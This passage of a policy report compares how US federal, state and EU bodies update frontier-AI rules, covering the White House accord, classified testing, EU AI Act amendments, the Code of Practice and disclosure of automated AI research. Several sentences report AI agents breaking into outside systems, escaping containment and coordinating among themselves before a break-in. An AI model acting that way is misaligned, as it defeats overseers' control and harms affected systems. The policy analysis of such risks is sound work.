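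The public has no formal chance to comment on these private standards, because notice and comment applies to rules made by agencies. Trump promised that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, among others, but officials can choose whom to hear and don't have to reply. The public has a slightly better chance to comment on the risk study, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally lets anyone send a written statement to an outside panel like the president's science council, though the panel doesn't have to answer it.

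The accord is legally voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty. Some developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and all the Chinese companies, did not sign it.

Some of the promises could still become legally enforceable indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it could sue a company that advertised an outside audit and never had one. California also penalizes large developers that break their own published frameworks, and New York will do the same from January 1. If a company copied its new standards into its framework, either state's attorney general could enforce them. The accord doesn't require companies to do this, and a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against it.

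The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Congress codifies the steps, it will probably begin with whatever the companies have written by then, much as OSHA began in 1971 with a list from a private association.

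### What agencies know that the public doesn't

Suppose a model gives detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus. An outside biologist might find them alarming. A government weapons scientist might know from classified work that one of the steps always fails, so the model is less dangerous than it looks. Or the scientist might know that a supposedly difficult step has an easy shortcut, which the instructions include. Intelligence officers might add that a particular group is trying to make that virus. Most public commenters don't have this knowledge, and the people who do can't put it in a public comment.

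The government has tried to bring such people together before. In November 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute set up a joint group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others. Its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The institute, which knew how to test models, could draw on the other agencies' knowledge of which answers would really help an attacker.

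In a similar partnership in 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, built a working filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic could have built a filter alone, but it would have struggled to judge which questions were worrying, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

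Agencies can also examine a model before its release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, early access to new models (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design classified tests. The National Security Agency then decides which models are advanced enough for the order to cover. The developers of those models can volunteer up to 30 days of access before release.

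With early access, officials can have a problem fixed before it hurts anyone. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. The company objected that the request was excessive for the safety issues officials had found. Outsiders can't judge that objection without a public account of those issues.

### Secrecy, overlap and the president

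Secrecy makes agencies' mistakes harder to catch. METR could correct the Commerce Department's reporting rule only because the department had published the draft. If a classified test contained a similar mistake, only the officials and companies with access to the test could notice it.

In September, 28 groups asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the June order. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups accept that parts of the framework may need to stay secret, but ask for its standards, requirements and structure. They warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could shut out smaller developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the libertarian Americans for Prosperity.

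Agencies can also get in each other's way. Responsibility has moved around a lot, though there is little evidence of open rivalry. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models are covered, Commerce helps design the tests, and the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for sharing information with companies and infrastructure operators. The commerce secretary was added to the consultations late, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's models. In July the Treasury secretary was backing a plan for a new regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in October the director of national intelligence took the lead. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in its model could reasonably be unsure which agency to tell. Michael's reporting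 system might settle that if it continues after the task force ends.

The bigger weakness is that all of this depends on what the president wants. Trump postponed signing the June order after the industry complained about overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, but the final order allows 30 and rules out any licensing requirement. An agency can also weaken a proposed rule under pressure, but it must do so publicly and may have to defend its reasons in court.

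The companies' minimum standards are due on January 31, 12 days before the task force's 120 days run out. If Trump lets the task force expire, it will have only those 12 days to review the standards, and it may disband before the auditors finish their first reports.

### Hazard levels or an industry watchdog

Two proposals from 2026 would replace these improvised arrangements with more permanent ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November, would have federal agencies jointly set hazard levels within six months. The plan the Treasury helped develop in July would create an independent AI regulator similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

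The brokerage industry funds FINRA, a private body that most brokerage firms must join by law. It drafts rules for its members, but the SEC normally publishes them for public comment and decides whether to approve them. Members that break the rules face fines or expulsion. So, unlike the accord, the FINRA model can combine industry expertise with public comment and binding rules. The Treasury plan left open how to fund the AI version, what tests it would run and how much control the SEC would have.

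Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan the same month. He wanted a board of independent technical experts, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to review models. The board would work with agencies and national laboratories on tests for areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea. Their support would make the board easier to set up, but it may also be a sign that they don't expect the board to be strict.

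Industry money would help the government, which struggles to match what AI companies pay technical staff, but it would also give the companies leverage over the people who judge them. Having agencies set the hazard levels would avoid that. Agency officials could also use classified knowledge directly, while a private body would need security clearances or help from the laboratories.

Joint decisions are slow, though, because any one department can hold up the rest. Open-weight models could catch up in the meantime, so the agencies would need to revise the levels regularly. A watchdog with permanent staff could change its tests without departments having to negotiate each time.

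Neither proposal would bind developers by itself. A hazard level matters only if a law or rule ties a duty to it, such as stronger security for models above a certain level. Making developers join a watchdog would very likely take an act of Congress, as it did for brokers.

The two ideas fit together fairly well, since agencies could set the levels and the watchdog could test models against them. The agencies could also publish the levels for comment while keeping the test questions secret. An attacker would learn little from reading that a model counts as highly hazardous once it can guide a novice through making a virus. Public comment might also reveal gaps, such as the lack of a level for a model that manipulates its users.

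## The European Union: lists that the Commission can amend

None of the American state laws on frontier models lets an official add a new kind of harm to its list. The European Union's AI Act gives a similar power to the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law. The Commission can add high-risk uses of AI and change the computing threshold for general-purpose models without a new law. It does not appear to have done either by early December 2026. For frontier models, the EU relies more on a code of practice that lists four risks and directs developers to look for others.

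### What the Commission can change

The Act, in force since August 2024, regulates most AI according to its use. Article 5 bans a few practices. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as scanning job applications, in eight areas. Systems for these uses will have to meet safety requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties on models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

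| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Test for a change |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight areas | The Commission, by delegated act | A new use must be at least as risky as those already listed |
| The eight areas | Parliament and the Council, by new law | None |
| Prohibited practices | Parliament and the Council, by new law | None |
| The threshold of 10^25 operations | The Commission, by delegated act | The threshold must reflect the state of the art |

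The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that, under the first test, a new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh how widely people are likely to use the system, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do.

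Some commenters said the list does not clearly cover software that screens tenants. The Commission could probably add it. Tenant screening seems a plausible fit for one of the eight areas, access to essential private services. The list already includes credit scoring, and losing a home because of a faulty score is arguably as bad as losing a loan. A companionship chatbot fits none of the areas well, so covering it would probably take a new law even if the evidence of harm were strong. The Commission does not have to review the eight areas until August 2028.

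The Commission can remove a use from the list only if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. This makes removal harder than it would be under a simple power to amend, and partly addresses the worry that a later administration could use an updating power to empty the list.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six months. If neither objects, the change becomes law without a vote. The Commission holds these powers until August 2029, and they renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

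### The first yearly review

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess the high-risk uses and prohibited practices once a year. The Commission published its first assessment on May 20, 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It used all three of the usual tools: it asked member states for their views, held a public consultation, and had its AI Office, the unit that oversees general-purpose models, study records of AI incidents.

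Most member states that responded wanted no changes yet, mainly because they had little experience with the rules. The consultation ran for six weeks in the summer of 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society groups. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and about 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list. The European Commission reported that many of the others thought the lists were sufficient, but it counted everyone who had skipped the question as satisfied. Many of those who skipped it may have responded only to comment on something else, since the consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules.

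For the more ambitious incident study, officials sorted 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly from news reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. Officials looked more closely at about 30%, or more than 1,100, to check whether the existing prohibitions or high-risk uses covered them.

They found one clear gap. Article 5 bans AI that manipulates people into harmful behavior, but the ban did not cover systems that make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, because those systems do not manipulate their victims. Commenters had also raised sexual deepfakes, so the problem came up through two of the three tools.

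The Commission marked many other subjects for monitoring, including companion chatbots, AI-enabled scams, debt collection and political disinformation. Disinformation falls within an existing area (democratic processes) but not clearly within any listed use. The Commission could have considered a delegated act, but it chose to clarify the existing wording in guidelines first. Guidelines are quicker, but they cannot extend the list very far.

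Some of the evidence was old by the time the report came out. One member state suggested in 2025 that the EU ban AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other laws probably covered the risk and put it on the monitoring list. It published that judgment a month after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities.

The method also favored dangers that had already caused harm, because officials excluded "hypothetical" incidents, meaning those that had caused no harm when the monitor recorded them. This makes sense for deciding whether a use is as harmful as one on the list, but it is a poor way to find new dangers because it excludes early warnings. The next assessment is due in 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

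### New prohibitions, by the ordinary route

Legislators had agreed to fill the gap before the review officially reported it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council committed itself to the negotiated text on May 13, 2026, a week before the Commission adopted its review, and Parliament approved the text in June. The law took effect on July 27. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

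The Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5, and they have applied since December 2, according to a law firm's summary, Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another firm's summary, says they concern sexual deepfakes. The review's findings may have reached the negotiators informally, but the published report cannot have prompted the change.

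The legislative process took about eight months, which is unusually fast for an EU law and less time than the Commission needed to turn its 2025 consultation into a report. Legislators hurried because the rules on high-risk uses would otherwise have started to apply on August 2, before the supporting standards were ready. They might take much longer to respond to a new danger when there is no such deadline.

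The Omnibus seems to have left the Commission's amending powers in place, but it will make them harder to use well. It delayed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to December 2027, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission had already said that it could not judge the high-risk list properly without practical experience, and it will now have only 20 months of that experience before its powers come up for renewal.

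### Moving the threshold for models

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it allows the threshold to be either raised or lowered. At the Reason Foundation's rate of efficiency gains, an ability that took 10^25 operations when the AI Act entered into force would take about 3 × 10^24 today, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. But "state of the art" could also support raising it, much as "frontier" could in California's yearly review.

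The threshold matters less in Europe, though, because the Commission can also designate individual models below it. The Commission decides whether such a model is as capable or as influential as those above the threshold, using criteria such as its size, its training data and how many people use it. A dangerous model below the threshold can therefore come under the strictest rules without any amendment, but only if someone notices it.

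### The scientific panel's alerts

The Act gives part of that job to a panel of independent experts. Most of its 60 members are academics, and none may have a conflict of interest with an AI developer. The Commission appointed them on June 1, 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, is a member.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on the ground that a general-purpose model may pose a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it may meet the conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 experts, and must name a contact at the developer and give facts and reasons. The first ground does not refer to any list, so the experts could raise a danger that no legislator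 had thought of.

After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter under Article 90 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), once it has informed the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. It can demand documents, test the model itself, ask the developer to reduce the risk, or designate the model as posing systemic risk. The AI Office must tell the Board about any such measures, but it does not have to take them. An alert is still stronger than an ordinary expert report because it goes to an office that can act at once.

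The panel does not appear to have issued an alert so far, and its first big task did not come from one. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, the panel held a special meeting on October 9 on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

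The AI Office did not need an alert about incidents already in the news. Alerts would matter more for a danger the office had missed, but the panel has limited means of finding one itself. If a third of its members agree, they can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. Otherwise they depend on published research and what the office shows them.

The Act's scope could also be an obstacle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. The Commission could answer that a company's duties for its released models include how it runs its tests. A court may have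 to decide, and amending the Act's lists would not settle the question.

### How the Code of Practice came about

Article 55 of the AI Act requires, in general terms, that developers of models with systemic risk assess and reduce that risk. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and those that don't must show this another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

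Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. They began in September 2024 and published drafts in November, December and March. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

The named risks changed along the way. The first draft listed six:

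- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination;
- the use of models to automate AI research.

By the third draft only the first four were left. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a list of further risks that developers could consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that protections they had meant to be mandatory were now optional. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process because it thought the draft did too little to protect reliable information.

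Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. The drafters held separate workshops with developers, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. The workshops made practical sense because developers understood the technology and the Code would achieve little if none of them signed. But because the Code needed their signatures, developers could also threaten not to sign, and civil society groups had no similar leverage.

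Industry did not get everything it wanted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. The final Code also restored some of what the third draft had weakened by requiring developers to search for risks beyond the four.

### Four named risks and a search for others

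The safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory with a covered model must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation includes distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations, so a model that secretly pushed many people toward self-harm would probably count.

The developer must also look for risks that the Code does not name. Put in order, the process runs roughly like this:

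1. The developer lists risks that its model could create in five broad fields: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It must consider research, past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.
2. It studies each risk on the list, including how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and which of the model's abilities or tendencies might cause it.
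3. It decides which of these risks are systemic, using the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.
4. It adds the four named risks, whatever it decided in the third step.
5. It writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behavior.
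6. It describes the process and the results in a report to the AI Office.

Suppose a developer reads studies suggesting that some people withdraw from friends and family after months of daily conversation with a chatbot. This is a possible risk to public health, so the developer lists it in the first step. In the second step, the developer finds that the harm builds up slowly, is hard to reverse, and comes from the model's memory and its tendency to flatter.

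At the third step, the developer might drop the risk, arguing that older, weaker chatbots have the same effect and so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Another developer might keep it, reasoning that dependence grows as models become more convincing. Both readings are defensible. A developer that keeps the risk must handle it with the same process as the risk of biological weapons, including tests, a limit on acceptable risk, and safeguards if the model exceeds that limit.

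### Does the search solve the problem?

The Code partly solves the problem of keeping requirements current. Unlike the American state laws, it makes developers look for unlisted harms, so testing for a new danger doesn't have to wait for a legal amendment. The AI Office can read how a developer looked for these harms and ask why it dismissed any of them.

But the companies make the hardest judgment in this search, and they have reasons to find few risks, since each extra one means more tests, more safeguards and perhaps a later release. Because the Code can only require a process, a developer could follow all six steps carelessly and report no risks beyond the four named ones. Outside evaluators, whom the Code requires in many cases, are only a partial check because they mostly test for risks the developer has already identified.

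In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, made a similar criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On August 2, the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models and impose fines. Its evaluation unit had 36 people at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs of models evading human control (The Irish Times, 2026).

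Even a small office can compare developers' reports, which no developer can do. If one company identifies emotional dependence as a systemic risk and four others with similar chatbots do not mention it, the office can ask the four why. It can also tell all signatories about the risk, and they must then take that information into account in the first step. One company's discovery could reach the rest of the industry this way within weeks. This is probably the most promising feature of the European system, but it works only if the office reads the reports closely and at least one developer has searched honestly for risks.

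It would also help if each company made someone clearly responsible for the search for risks. The Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties and offers a detailed checklist. The people in the assurance role would be the natural ones to check whether the search was serious, because a risk that nobody has identified has no owner.

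### Updating the Code

The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions of the Code "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge, but sets no date for them. The original Code took a little over nine months to write, and revising the named risks would reopen the same arguments with the same companies. It is easier for the Commission to clarify what a passage means, which it can do without renegotiating the text, as the interpretive report on responsibilities shows.

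Developers also have to reassess their own safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if something important changes, so the safeguards can keep improving without changes to the Code's text.

The automation of AI research will be a good test of these arrangements. The drafters dropped it as a named risk, although the final Code still mentions it among the abilities that could lead to other risks. The panel discussed self-improving AI at its October 2026 meeting, and the member states' representatives took stock of automated AI research on November 18, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*. The AI Office could tell signatories at any time to consider it in their searches for risks. Making it a fifth named risk, which no signatory could dismiss, would require a new version of the Code, and a company that objected could refuse to sign that version.

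## The cases compared

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, such as writing code and running experiments. The American definitions of catastrophic risk don't mention this, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines, and METR asked the Commerce Department in 2024 to collect data on the subject. In September 2026, two disclosures from leading labs showed AI increasingly building the next version of itself, according to Barrett's *AI is now building its own successor* (2026). State, federal and European officials could all respond to this concern, so we can use it to compare how each system handles a danger missing from its lists.

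### A danger that fits no definition

Automated research could speed up progress on every dangerous ability at once, faster than tests and rules can be updated. People also check less of the research as AI does more of it. But a faster research program does not itself kill people in a single incident, so the state laws require a developer to address it only as a possible cause of a listed harm, most likely a model escaping its developer's control.

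Companies and their staff have raised the concern themselves. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that a federal center measure how far AI can improve itself, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

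Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a disclosure duty in October. Major developers would have to tell federal officials whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), explains how such a duty could work:

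- Every quarter, each developer files confidential figures, such as the share of its computing power that goes to AI working autonomously and the share of the results that a person examines.
- If the automation changes materially between filings, the developer reports this within four business days of discovering it.
- The developer publishes a summary only of the part about safety, evaluation and oversight.
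- The government publishes aggregated reports and uses the findings when it next revises its safety standards.

Suppose a company reports that in the first quarter of 2028, AI agents working alone used 20% of its research computing and employees checked half of the agents' output. On Wednesday, May 10, it finds that a new model has raised the agents' share of computing to 60%, and that employees can now check only 5% of the agents' output. Officials would find out by May 16 under the four-day rule, but not until July if the company only had to file quarterly.

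Computing power is a sensible measure because an auditor can check it, whereas a company's estimate of the hours it has saved is mostly guesswork. But computing power is only a rough guide to importance, since an agent might use very little of it to find an idea that makes the next model much more capable. The company would also decide what counts as a "material" change, much as it would have decided what counted as "unforeseen" under Chaudhry's 2024 proposal.

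### How soon could a duty apply?

ARI wants Congress to create the duty, but other bodies could create something similar. The dates in the table are the earliest possible ones, and rest on these assumptions:

- Someone formally raises the concern in January 2027, and the body responsible starts work at once.
- California's legislature passes an ordinary bill in 2027, which takes effect on the following January 1.
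- New York's office, DIGIT, needs seven or eight months to write a single reporting rule.
- The president signs a federal bill on July 1, 2027, and the Commerce Department writes the rules within 180 days.
- Revising the EU's Code of Practice takes as long as writing it did, a little over nine months.
- No court blocks the duty.

| Route | Who could raise it | Who must respond | Earliest binding duty | Where it could stall |
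|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office alerts companies that signed the Code | The office or its scientific panel | Signatories must consider it | Early 2027 | A developer decides the risk is not systemic |
| New York: reporting rule | Anyone | Nobody, until DIGIT proposes a rule | August or September 2027 | DIGIT's small staff; a lawsuit; federal preemption |
| EU: fifth named risk in the Code | Anyone | Nobody | October 2027 | Developers refuse to sign |
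| California: new law | Anyone; a state study already has | Nobody | January 1, 2028 | The legislature |
| Congress: ARI's disclosure duty | Anyone | Nobody, until Commerce proposes rules | January 27, 2028 | Congress; the details left to rulemaking |
| Congress: FRONTIER Act | Commenters on the first rules | The Under Secretary must answer significant comments | July 1, 2028 | Congress; the fixed definition of catastrophic risk |
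| White House task force | Companies, agencies, the president's science council | Nobody | None | The task force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027 |

The earliest duties are mostly the weakest. In the EU, a developer that heard from the AI Office would have to think about automated research, but could then decide that it was not a systemic risk. New York could make developers report what they were doing but not stop them. A federal framework rule could require tests and safeguards, though only as a way of preventing a listed harm such as loss of control. California's November study went furthest, recommending that the state be able to cap the use of AI to develop its successors. (With a two-thirds vote in both houses, California could put a law into effect immediately.)

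New York's route is the most promising in the short term. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* highlights DIGIT's power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". ARI's quarterly filings fit that description. DIGIT would also have a stronger case for acting on automated research than on a danger like psychological manipulation, because automated research bears directly on loss of control, which the act lists.

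But if the federal FRONTIER Act became law on July 1, 2027, it would probably block the New York rule a month or two before that rule took effect, and the Act's own framework duty would not start for another year. A separate Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, though it would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The FRONTIER Act might leave California's cap in place, because it blocks state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports but not limits on how companies use AI.

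The European route has a different weakness. Automated research mostly happens before a model goes on the market, when the AI Act's research exemption may apply, so a developer might cite the exemption and refuse to answer the AI Office's questions about that research.

ARI's October proposal came out while the White House task force was still shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The task force could ask the six companies that signed the White House accord to add automated research to their internal standards by January 31. That would be the quickest result of all, but the companies could later drop the addition.

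METR first raised the danger in a public comment to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, in October 2024. Even if New York meets the date in the table, an American duty to report on the danger will come almost three years after that comment.

### The three tools on five points

| | Public comment | Interagency review | Commissioned study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unlisted risks | Good on flaws in a draft, fair on new risks | Fair, and best where the evidence is secret | Good if the question is open, poor if it is narrow |
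| Speed | Weeks to collect, often years to use | Weeks or months | Two months to a year, plus time to act |
| Who has most influence | Organized businesses | The president | Whoever sets the question and picks the authors |
| Secret information | Poor | Good, but mistakes are hard to catch | Depends on what the authors can see |
| Must anyone act? | The agency must answer comments to finish a rule | No | Usually not |

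Studies have found the most gaps when their scope was left open. California's November study proposed several powers that the state's yearly review is not instructed to consider. The EU's first review used all three tools but found only one clear gap, sexual deepfakes, partly because officials left out incidents that had not yet caused harm. Comments have a better record of catching mistakes than of finding new dangers. Security researchers stopped an export rule that would have covered their own defensive work, but METR's comment on automated research was unusual in raising a new danger. Interagency review is hard to judge because much of it is secret. The White House accord quickly covered AI models that break into outside systems, but the companies had already disclosed those break-ins.

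Collecting comments takes a month or two, and the delay comes afterwards. The export rule on hacking tools took more than six years to fix. Federal officials and companies agreed on dates for the accord's safety promises in about two months, mainly because they skipped the steps that make a promise enforceable. California went from Newsom's veto to SB 53 in a year, including the time for the study. Among these cases, that was the fastest a study led to binding duties on frontier developers.

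Businesses dominate public comments, as the research on federal rulemaking found, but they also had a large say in California's legislature and in the EU's Code, so moving a decision from an agency to a legislature does not remove their influence. The president has more influence over agencies than any company does. For example, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). (It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) A commissioned study can be more independent, but not if the person in charge has already taken a side, as David Sacks has on government approval of AI models.

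Agencies handle secret information best. Anthropic needed the National Nuclear Security Administration's help to build its filter for questions about nuclear technology, and public comment could not have supplied the knowledge it needed. But outsiders can correct only what they can see, such as BIS's published draft. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the testing center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders now have little chance of correcting it. Brad Carson, ARI's president, made a similar objection to the White House's unpublished framework for AI developers, arguing in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that rules can't restrain AI companies unless outsiders can read them.

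Reports to legislatures fall in between. New York's office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to IRMI's summary of the act, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. This is reasonable for a public report, but the governor and legislative leaders receive the same version, so they might have to decide on a new duty without seeing the evidence for it. Giving them a confidential annex as well would solve this.

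Of the three tools, only public comment normally requires an agency to respond, and the agency doesn't have to if it never finishes the rule. BIS never finished its rule, so it never had to answer METR. Nobody had to answer California's working group either, yet legislators followed much of its advice within months. Political interest seems to have mattered more than legal duty in both cases.

### Can the public name risks that only developers can see?

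People outside the labs can identify some risks because they can often reason from what a model does today to what a better one might do. METR did not need access to a company's servers to see that AI might speed up AI research, and I. J. Good described the basic idea decades before anyone could test it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that "neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. This overstates the problem, since companies publish some test results and outside researchers can test released models. But safety claims rely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose, as the Federation of American Scientists (2026) points out in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*.

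Some dangers would also be very hard to guess. Almost anyone could have predicted that an AI agent might break out of a test, but it would have been much harder to predict that several agents would first find a way to communicate, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. That detail matters for choosing safeguards, and at first only the company could have supplied it.

METR tests models professionally, and few commenters have similar expertise. Any list of dangers that commenters named also leaves out the ones they missed, so these cases probably make public comment look better than it is.

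Outsiders may be most useful in choosing which questions an agency asks AI companies. METR and ARI have both proposed specific measurements of automated research, and anyone can debate whether those are the right ones without seeing a company's answers. So an agency could take public comments on its questionnaire and keep the companies' answers confidential.

### Does fast updating cost legal durability?

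OSHA's 1989 exposure limits are the strongest evidence that requirements made quickly are less likely to last. The agency finished them within seven months of proposing them, and a court later struck them all down. Commerce's letter restricting Anthropic's models took effect immediately and lasted only weeks.

But slower procedures have not guaranteed durability either. BIS asked for comments on its reporting rule, but the rule did not survive the change of administration. The EPA's 2024 limit for fine particles went through the full process, but the agency has stopped defending it. By contrast, the EU banned two kinds of sexual deepfake about eight months after the Commission proposed its simplification law, and the bans should last because Parliament and the Council passed them as legislation.

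OSHA lost because it could not justify individual limits. More time would have helped only if the agency had used it to gather evidence. The courts had little chance to settle anything about Commerce's letter to Anthropic, because the department itself reversed the decision. So speed is a legal problem mainly when an agency fails to gather the evidence or exceeds its powers. A legislature can move faster because it does not have to build the same kind of record.

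For automated research, this favors a disclosure duty over a cap. DIGIT could justify asking for figures by citing the companies' statements that AI helps build their models. A cap would need evidence that a particular level of automation is dangerous, which nobody has yet, though the disclosures might provide it.

### Does frequent change make rules harder to follow?

There is less evidence on this than one might expect. Critics of AI regulation complain more often about differences between places than about changes over time. For example, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. That is a good argument for one federal standard, but a federal standard can still change more often than a patchwork does.

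Changing the questions on a form should cost large companies little. BIS estimated that its reporting rule would take each company 333 hours a year. Even ten times that would have been less than the work of two full-time employees, at companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. The developers covered by the state laws review their own safety frameworks every year, and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to keep updating their standards, so they can evidently accept some change when they control it.

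Changing who is covered costs more, because a newly covered company may have to build a safety program from scratch. Changing deadlines can also be unfair to companies that prepared on time. The EU delayed its duties for many high-risk systems by 16 months shortly before they were due to start, so these companies had spent money earlier than their slower competitors. A fixed notice period, like the 180 days in the FRONTIER Act for new thresholds, would reduce both problems.

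Frequent changes can hurt the government too. If officials redefine "autonomous work" every quarter, they can't tell whether a rise in the reported figure from 20% to 60% comes from a change in the research or in the definition. ARI's blueprint handles this fairly well by fixing the broad categories in law and leaving the measurement rules to an agency. Officials could add questions at any time but keep the main ones the same for a few years.

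### Incident reports that trigger a review

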